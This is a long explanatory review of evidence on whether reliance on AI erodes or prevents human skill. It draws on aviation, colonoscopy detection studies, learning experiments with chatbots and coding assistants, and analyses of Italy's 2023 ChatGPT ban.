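Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also contributed. Still, any loss of manual skill was too small to cancel out the other improvements.

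This is possible because the danger depends on both how often people have to take over and how well they do it. Suppose a fleet has 100 emergencies a year and its pilots mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten but leaves pilots so out of practice that they mishandle 20%, there are only two accidents. Passengers are safer even though the pilots are four times as likely to mishandle an emergency, and removing the automation to preserve the pilots' skill would lead to more deaths.

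The same reasoning may justify letting AI take over work that it does more reliably than people, even if people get worse at doing it unaided. But it assumes that failures stay rare and mostly independent of each other. Ice in one aircraft's probes forces only its own crew to fly by hand, whereas an outage at a large AI provider can cut off all its customers at once, as happened in September 2026.

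### What does not carry over to AI

Aviation also has safeguards that most users of AI lack. Airline pilots must hold a licence and a qualification for the type of aircraft they fly, and must pass regular checks. American pilots who go six months without flying on instruments must meet further requirements before they resume. Most programmers, analysts and office staff who work with AI face no comparable test of whether they can still do the job without it.

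Cockpits also keep trained people at the controls while the autopilot flies, but a company that gives a task to AI may move or dismiss the people who used to do it. Air France's crews trained twice a year in simulators, where they could make mistakes safely. An organisation can rehearse some AI failures by switching the system off for a day, but many office tasks have no agreed measure of success as clear as staying within 300 feet of a target altitude.

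Air France 447's recorders held about 1,300 types of measurement and two hours of cockpit sound, so investigators at the BEA could reconstruct the pilots' actions second by second. Without similar records, an organisation that copes badly with an AI failure may not be able to tell whether its staff lacked skill, time, information or authority.

Even aviation's safeguards missed important weaknesses. Before the crash, Air France, Airbus and the authorities exchanged much technical information about iced probes but did not recognise that crews repeatedly failed to apply the relevant procedure. French inspectors checked only about one in every 4,000 Air France flights, and crews generally knew how to behave during an inspection. Organisations that never test their staff without AI are even less likely to notice such a problem.

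People who take over from AI may have more time than pilots do. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, whereas much office work can wait for hours. In such work, how quickly people first react matters less than whether enough of them still know how to do the job.

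## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

The pilots in the 747 experiment took the test only once, so the researchers could not tell how much skill the pilots had lost. Many hospitals already record how well their doctors perform, so they can more easily compare performance before and after adopting AI. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced Polish doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths less often after their clinics had started using it than before. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline, and the Polish result has several possible explanations besides lost skill. There is much less evidence from other professions.

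### The Polish study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so endoscopists remove them. AI detection systems analyse the video live and mark suspected polyps on the screen.

An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. The rate is a rough measure, since finding five adenomas in a patient counts the same as finding one. It also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

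Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the system arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. That left 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 endoscopists, who averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

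Before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' age, sex and symptoms, and estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma (colonoscopies with one divided by colonoscopies without) were 31% lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

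### Other explanations for the drop

The endoscopists were much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether they were rushing. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important because inspection time can strongly affect detection.

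The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

The drop was also uneven across centres. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that part of this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to have a more ordinary three months next, even if its doctors are just as skilled.

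The results with AI raise a further doubt. After the AI arrived, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it arrived. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working unaided, one might expect the AI to make up for it. A decline both with and without AI could mean that they had become less attentive in general, but busier clinics or different patients would explain it at least as well.

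Critics also cite the study's other measures, but these are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas held steady, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but they were so rare that the study could have missed even a large decline.

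### Lost skill or a change of habit?

Even if the AI caused the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The endoscopists did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it, which is closer to a change of habit than to a skill lost through disuse. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when an AI system was marking polyps, and another experiment in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that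 endoscopists with AI wait for it to mark polyps instead of searching systematically. Someone with that habit might keep waiting when the system is off, but this is a guess, because the Polish study did not track the endoscopists' eyes.

Another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), describes the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might watch each video frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining and to judge which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues do not see this as harmful in itself, but think it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is missing or misleading. The Polish study did not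 measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else.

Whether an endoscopist has lost a skill or only changed a habit mainly affects how quickly they would recover if AI became unavailable. On the first day, patients would be equally badly served in either case. But an endoscopist who has stopped searching carefully might recover after a reminder and a few days' work, while one who can no longer recognise a flat or faint polyp would need retraining.

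In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also agreed that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that take more mental effort to detect and that the study's detection rate did not include.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

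Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Between January 2021 and December 2023, a Japanese centre had AI detection in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI. The study excluded colonoscopies by novices, and 53 endoscopists took part, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

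Okumura and colleagues separated endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced from those with lower rates. They tracked each group using cumulative summation, a running total of how far results are above or below an expected level. A lasting change in performance shows up as a change in the total's slope. When working without AI, the stronger group kept improving and the weaker group showed no significant change.

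An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of the AI does not deskill endoscopists, and suggested that it may even teach the better ones. But endoscopists can also improve over three years through experience alone. The study compared colonoscopies with and without AI but had no separate group of endoscopists who never used it, so it cannot show whether the AI helped the stronger endoscopists learn, made no difference, or slowed them down. The editorial notes that the study covered only one centre and that the AI system's developers were among the researchers. It also wrongly states that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

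A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, endoscopists without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger than endoscopists with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Another possible explanation is that the patients examined without AI were sicker despite the matching, since the study did not assign patients at random. Neither explanation would mean that anyone had lost skill, but both are reasons not to judge endoscopists by the adenoma detection rate alone.

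The Polish and Japanese results do not necessarily conflict. In both studies, the endoscopists worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Budzyń and colleagues compared average performance in the months just before and after the AI arrived, while Okumura and colleagues looked at the trend over three years. An early dip followed by a recovery could fit both results. The Polish decline could also have come from busier clinics and the Japanese improvement from ordinary experience, in which case we can learn little about the effect of AI from either study.

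### Does unaided performance recover?

A Norwegian trial is the only one of the three studies that took the AI away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists perform colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after giving it up. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. This includes polyps that are not adenomas, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

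The experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate rose for three of the six and fell for the other three. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12).

| Study | Endoscopists | Comparison of work without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | Three months before AI arrived and three months after, with AI still in use on other days | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
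| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | Trend over three years, with AI still in use in other rooms | Stronger group improved, weaker group showed no significant change |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced (7 others were less experienced) | Before using AI and after giving it up | Experienced group went from 28.3% to 27.2%, no significant change |

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The bottom of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the trial cannot rule out a loss of that size. The AI also made no clear difference to how often the experienced endoscopists found polyps while they were using it (26.7% of colonoscopies). Pedersen and colleagues suggest they may have been less enthusiastic about the tool and not used it effectively. If they largely ignored it, they had little chance to become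 dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues think their result, together with the Polish one, suggests that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The Norwegian trial did not test the endoscopists without AI during the months when they were using it, so it did not show a drop from which they could recover. It also pooled all the colonoscopies done after the AI was removed, so a poor first week might not show up in the averages. The Polish study can't show what happens after AI is removed, because its centres were still using AI on other days, although Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori's reply refers to performance falling after the AI "was withdrawn".

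To measure recovery, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI before they start using it, during the period of use, in the first days after it is removed and again months later. None of the three studies did all of this. Knowing how long recovery takes would help hospitals plan for outages, because a month without AI would be much easier to cope with if doctors' skills returned in three days than if they stayed weaker all month.

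### Could the benefits outweigh the loss?

If the Polish drop was real and due to AI, it would also cast doubt on earlier trials that found a benefit from AI in colonoscopy. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, said that regular AI use may already have weakened the skills of endoscopists in those trials. Their results without AI would then be unusually poor, making the AI look better than it was. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

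A large American study largely avoids the problem because it compared hospitals that had received AI with hospitals that had not. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the Veterans Health Administration gave AI detection to 42 randomly chosen facilities and left 97 others without it. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. If endoscopists in the comparison group had no AI to use, regular use of it could not have weakened their skills, so the gain appears to be real, at least for adenomas.

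The study did not test how endoscopists who used AI would perform without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, called deskilling an open question. But its results give an idea of how large a loss of skill might be tolerable. Suppose that AI raises a hospital's detection rate by 4.2 points whenever it is working, as it did at the American facilities, and that endoscopists fall 6 points below their original level whenever it is not, as in Poland. The hospital would still find adenomas in more patients overall than it did before adopting AI, as long as the AI was unavailable less than about 40% of the time. This calculation combines results from two very different countries, and it ignores how dangerous each adenoma is and the chance that many hospitals lose the same AI at once.

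### What is known about other professions

Researchers have rarely tested experienced workers in this way outside colonoscopy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and found only one, the Polish study, that tested how doctors perform unaided after using AI. The review missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, but those are also about colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, which has a broader scope, describes the evidence from real workplaces as one contested observational study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

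Two experiments with radiologists show how strongly AI can influence experts while they are using it, but they are not evidence of deskilling. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists assessed breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of X-rays that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%. In the other, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it, so they clearly still had the skill.

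In other medical fields, there is little evidence beyond self-report. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) studied staff who used AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The staff said they were gradually becoming less sharp at planning by hand and checking plans, and one doctor worried that "we are slowly giving up the art of what we do". The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists, the specialists who work out radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch without AI, and considered the exercise a vivid example of deskilling. It was informal and involved too few people to show how common the problem is or how much skill they had lost. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the risk they perceived but did not test their skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states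 that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

Also, no published study appears to have tested experienced programmers or pathologists before they adopted AI and again, without it, after long use. Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because clinics already record an outcome that predicts whether patients will get cancer. Software companies may know how many changes their programmers ship with an AI agent, but they rarely record how well each programmer finds and fixes faults without one.

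## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill at all?

The endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies learned their work long before AI arrived. Beginners who use AI from the start may never learn to work without it. This possibility is easier to test than deskilling, because researchers can randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI. In several such experiments, people who had access to AI while practising later did worse on their own than those who had practised without it, especially if they used it to get answers. However, some ways of using AI did little or no harm, and in one study customer-service staff kept some of the gains they had made with AI when it stopped working.

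### Why never-skilling matters more in the long run

Lapsed experts relearn quickly, so they might be useful again before a month-long AI failure ended. Untrained colleagues would need the full training, which takes years in many professions.

Never-skilling also spreads through a profession as people retire. Suppose 1,000 people work in a profession and have 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year and 25 beginners replace them. If new beginners no longer learn to work without AI, 250 members will lack the skill after ten years and 500 after 20. The people who could have taught them will be retiring over the same period. If employers also hire fewer beginners, there will be fewer people to train.

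Never-skilling is a matter of degree, though. A programmer who never learns one tool still knows how to program and could probably learn the tool in a few days. The experiments so far test small skills like this one, and nobody has followed people who learned a whole profession with AI.

### Maths students with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

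The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had just their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with stricter instructions. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints these instructions, which told the model to ask for the student's own work before helping, to give as small a hint as possible, and never to reveal the full solution. They also included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

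Students without AI scored about 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this to about 42% (a relative improvement of 48%) and GPT Tutor to about 65% (127%). On the exam, students without AI scored about 32%, and GPT Tutor students scored about the same. Practising with GPT Base moderately lowered exam scores, to about 27%, a drop of about five percentage points, or 17% in relative terms.

Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

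Bastani and colleagues concluded that students using GPT Base were mostly copying its answers. The students' most common message was a request for the answer, and its arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as its errors of reasoning. GPT Base might instead have harmed students by teaching them mistakes, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers simply asked for one. But students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when its reasoning on the matching practice problem was often wrong. Later experiments also support the copying explanation, because they found similar harm with AI that could give correct answers.

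GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but students who used it did not learn measurably more than those who used their notes and textbooks. Most of the large advantage they had during practice disappeared when they had to work alone.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who already programmed regularly in Python. They had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before, although more than half had coded for at least seven years. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

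Anthropic, where the study was done, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, while those with AI typically ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by working through these errors. If so, beginners who use AI may get less practice in the skill they would need to check an AI agent's code or take over from it.

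The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six styles.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
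| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the AI about concepts or for explanations scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. Those who relied on it to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. But only two to seven people used the AI in each way, and they chose how to use it themselves. A more curious or capable programmer might ask better questions and also learn more, in which case the way they used the AI would not be the cause.

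### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some had help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so anyone who asked for an answer got a correct one at once. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

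People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Skipping is a reasonable measure of persistence here, because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score.

The comparison had a flaw, however. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by asking the AI, so the AI group may have kept more weak participants. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the others. The AI group again skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions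 correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others. So all three experiments found worse performance after AI use, but only two found a clear loss of persistence.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. Liu and colleagues caution that the way people used the AI may not have caused this difference, since participants chose how to use it. Another result supports that caution. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who had no access to it. Both groups had worked alone, so the AI can hardly explain that gap. Perhaps people who ignored it were keener or better at maths, although the groups had done about equally well on the three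 easy problems at the start.

These adults had presumably met fractions at school, so the experiments are better evidence about missed practice and willingness to try than about never-skilling. Willingness also matters for a fallback, because staff who know how to do a job may still give up too soon. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. It might also be larger after months of daily use.

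### Consultants who relied on ChatGPT

People can lose the skills they appear to gain from AI when it is taken away, even if they end up no worse than before. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 non-technical consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without ChatGPT on two 90-minute data-science tasks that were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone. Those with ChatGPT were briefly trained to use it, while the others learned to use websites that data scientists commonly consult. Of the 986 consultants, 487 completed both tasks.

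Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it on a coding task, 20 points higher on a statistics task and 18 points higher on a prediction task. On the coding task, they came close to the company's data scientists, who had worked without AI. But when the consultants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it earlier did no better than those who had not.

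An employer who saw only the first set of scores might conclude that these consultants could stand in for data scientists, but they could not do so during an outage. They had not lost anything either, unlike the Turkish students who fell behind their classmates. But the test was crude, with only five questions. One was to find the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, which is a poor measure of what somebody learned from three hours of data science. The test could have missed a modest gain or loss.

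The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became more confident that it could handle problems it couldn't solve. This danger is separate from failing to learn, because overconfident users are less likely to look for errors.

### Customer-service staff who kept their gains

The main evidence that learning can survive the loss of AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

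The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents were still more productive than they had been before they got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) add in *The Economics of Generative AI* that these agents also continued to outperform agents who had never used it, so greater experience may not fully explain the gain. The lasting gains were greatest among agents who had used the assistant for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely.

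This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of learning, because agents who followed the suggestions closely may also have been more eager to learn. It also covers one company and one kind of work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar pattern while the AI was available. Customer ratings rose most for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest. But it left long-term learning and deskilling to future research, so it does not show whether the improvement would last without the AI.

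### What separates harm from benefit

AI plausibly harms learning when it gives people answers but not when it makes them think. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers decided which students got which chatbot. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, and the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. GPT Tutor gave hints instead of solutions, had the correct answer to work from, and asked students to show their own attempt before it would help.

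In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints while they worked on algebra or statistics. People who received ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who received none, and did not differ significantly from those who received the tutors' hints. This suggests that AI can help people learn, but the study did not test a chatbot that simply gave answers.

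It is less clear whether learners must attempt a task before they get help. The programmers who asked only about concepts wrote their own code and learned about as much as people without AI. But the two programmers with the highest average score let the AI write the code first and then asked it questions. Perhaps people can learn from a finished answer if they work hard enough to understand it, but two people are too few to establish that. To find out, researchers would have to give some learners an explanation before they attempt the task and others the same explanation afterward, which none of these experiments did.

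The customer-service study fits the rule badly because its assistant supplied ready-made replies, and the agents who followed them most closely kept the largest gains. Tsipursky suggests in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (*Skeptic*, 2026) that agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and then handle another case. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. Tsipursky acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation.

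The result may also depend on what learners would have done without AI. The Turkish students would have worked through exercises designed to teach them, so they lost useful practice when they copied answers. A new support agent would have had fewer good examples to follow. The skills also differ. An agent can learn a good answer to a common question by reading it several times, whereas solving an equation or finding a fault in a program requires working out the steps oneself. If this is right, AI would harm beginners more in jobs that depend on diagnosis than in jobs that depend on knowing established answers.

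Better models alone may do little to change how well people learn with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that AI's effect on learning did not differ significantly between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or between shorter and longer periods of use. But the studies varied so much in other respects that the analysis could easily have missed such differences.

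### Minutes and months, not careers

The online experiments on fractions and reading lasted about 15 minutes, the programming experiment about an hour, and the consultants' two tasks up to three hours. The Turkish study spread its four sessions over a semester, but each exam came straight after the practice, so it did not measure what students remembered weeks later. Only the customer-service study followed people for months. None of these studies shows what happens to a doctor, engineer or programmer who trains with AI for years.

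The harm might fade as people learn to use AI better, but in all four sessions, most of the Turkish students with GPT Base kept asking for answers or pasting in the question, even though their exam scores counted towards their grades. They did not realise that they were learning less, so they may have seen no reason to stop. The harm might also grow as AI does more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents than with the chat assistant in their experiment, because agents require less participation, but they did not test this.

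In longer studies, it has so far been difficult to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared competitive programmers who trained before and after AI tools became available, and found that the newer ones practised differently. But people who had started shortly before the tools appeared practised much like the newer ones at the same stage of their careers. The difference was also largest on the problems that AI handled worst, so AI alone does not explain it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they could not. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and importance, so the pilot could not show that AI caused the gap.

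A convincing study would follow trainees with and without AI for several years and regularly test them all unaided. It may be hard to find trainees who will go without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still used it despite stricter warnings.

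## What happens when AI is suddenly unavailable?

In the learning experiments, some people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway because they still had access. An AI withdrawal (a sudden loss of access through an outage, a legal order or a deliberate shutdown) prevents this, so it is the nearest thing to a direct test of fallback competence. Researchers have so far measured mostly modest effects, but nearly all of these withdrawals were short or left other tools available. Organisations that lost older digital systems for weeks had more serious trouble.

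### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. The ban came without warning and had nothing to do with how well Italians were working, so economists could use it to study what happens when people lose the tool. They studied programmers because GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, keeps a public, timestamped record of their work.

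To estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the economists used a method called difference in differences. They measured how much programmers' output changed in Italy after the ban and subtracted the change over the same days in similar countries without a ban. They needed this comparison because Easter was approaching and programmers everywhere might have been changing their pace. The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian output would have changed as it did in the other countries.

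Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared just over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in Austria and France. This gives an estimated drop of 1.2 points, half the average chance of 2.4%. Broader measures of these developers' activity did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

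Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had lost time getting around the ban. Italians searched Google more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, but developers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests), an effect clearest among the more experienced. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed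 changes. The gain shrank later in the week.

ChatGPT's mistakes might explain this odd result. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions wrongly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners may have saved time once they stopped trying to use faulty code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. They had no data on how people used it.

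In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, and found that Italian developers produced 6.4% less during the ban than they would have otherwise. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

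| Analysis | Users | Periods compared | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Releases fell by about half among developers with a listed organisation, no significant change in other measures |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in overall output, less experienced developers more active |
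| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output fell by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the newest users |

### Why the answers differ

The two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky report different results partly because they counted different things. A developer can easily delay a release by a day or two while continuing to write code, so releases can halve even if very little work is lost.

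Bonabi and colleagues think their result differs from Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 result because they watched for longer, and software takes weeks to design, write and test. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues estimated a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban alone, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. The 2024 paper mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, which would miss a drop from ten code changes to five. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted the amount of work, and their results were similar.

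The studies also used different cutoffs between beginners and experts. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed developers as less experienced if their accounts dated from 2017 or later, which covered about half of their users and could include people with six years of practice. Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter of their users as novices. Account age is a rough measure of experience in both studies, since a veteran can open a new account.

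The 6.4% figure depends on the period used for comparison. Italian output had been falling slightly relative to France and Portugal since February, although no earlier week differed significantly from the last week before the ban. The weekly estimates suggest that the fall would be only about 4% if measured against just the four weeks before the ban.

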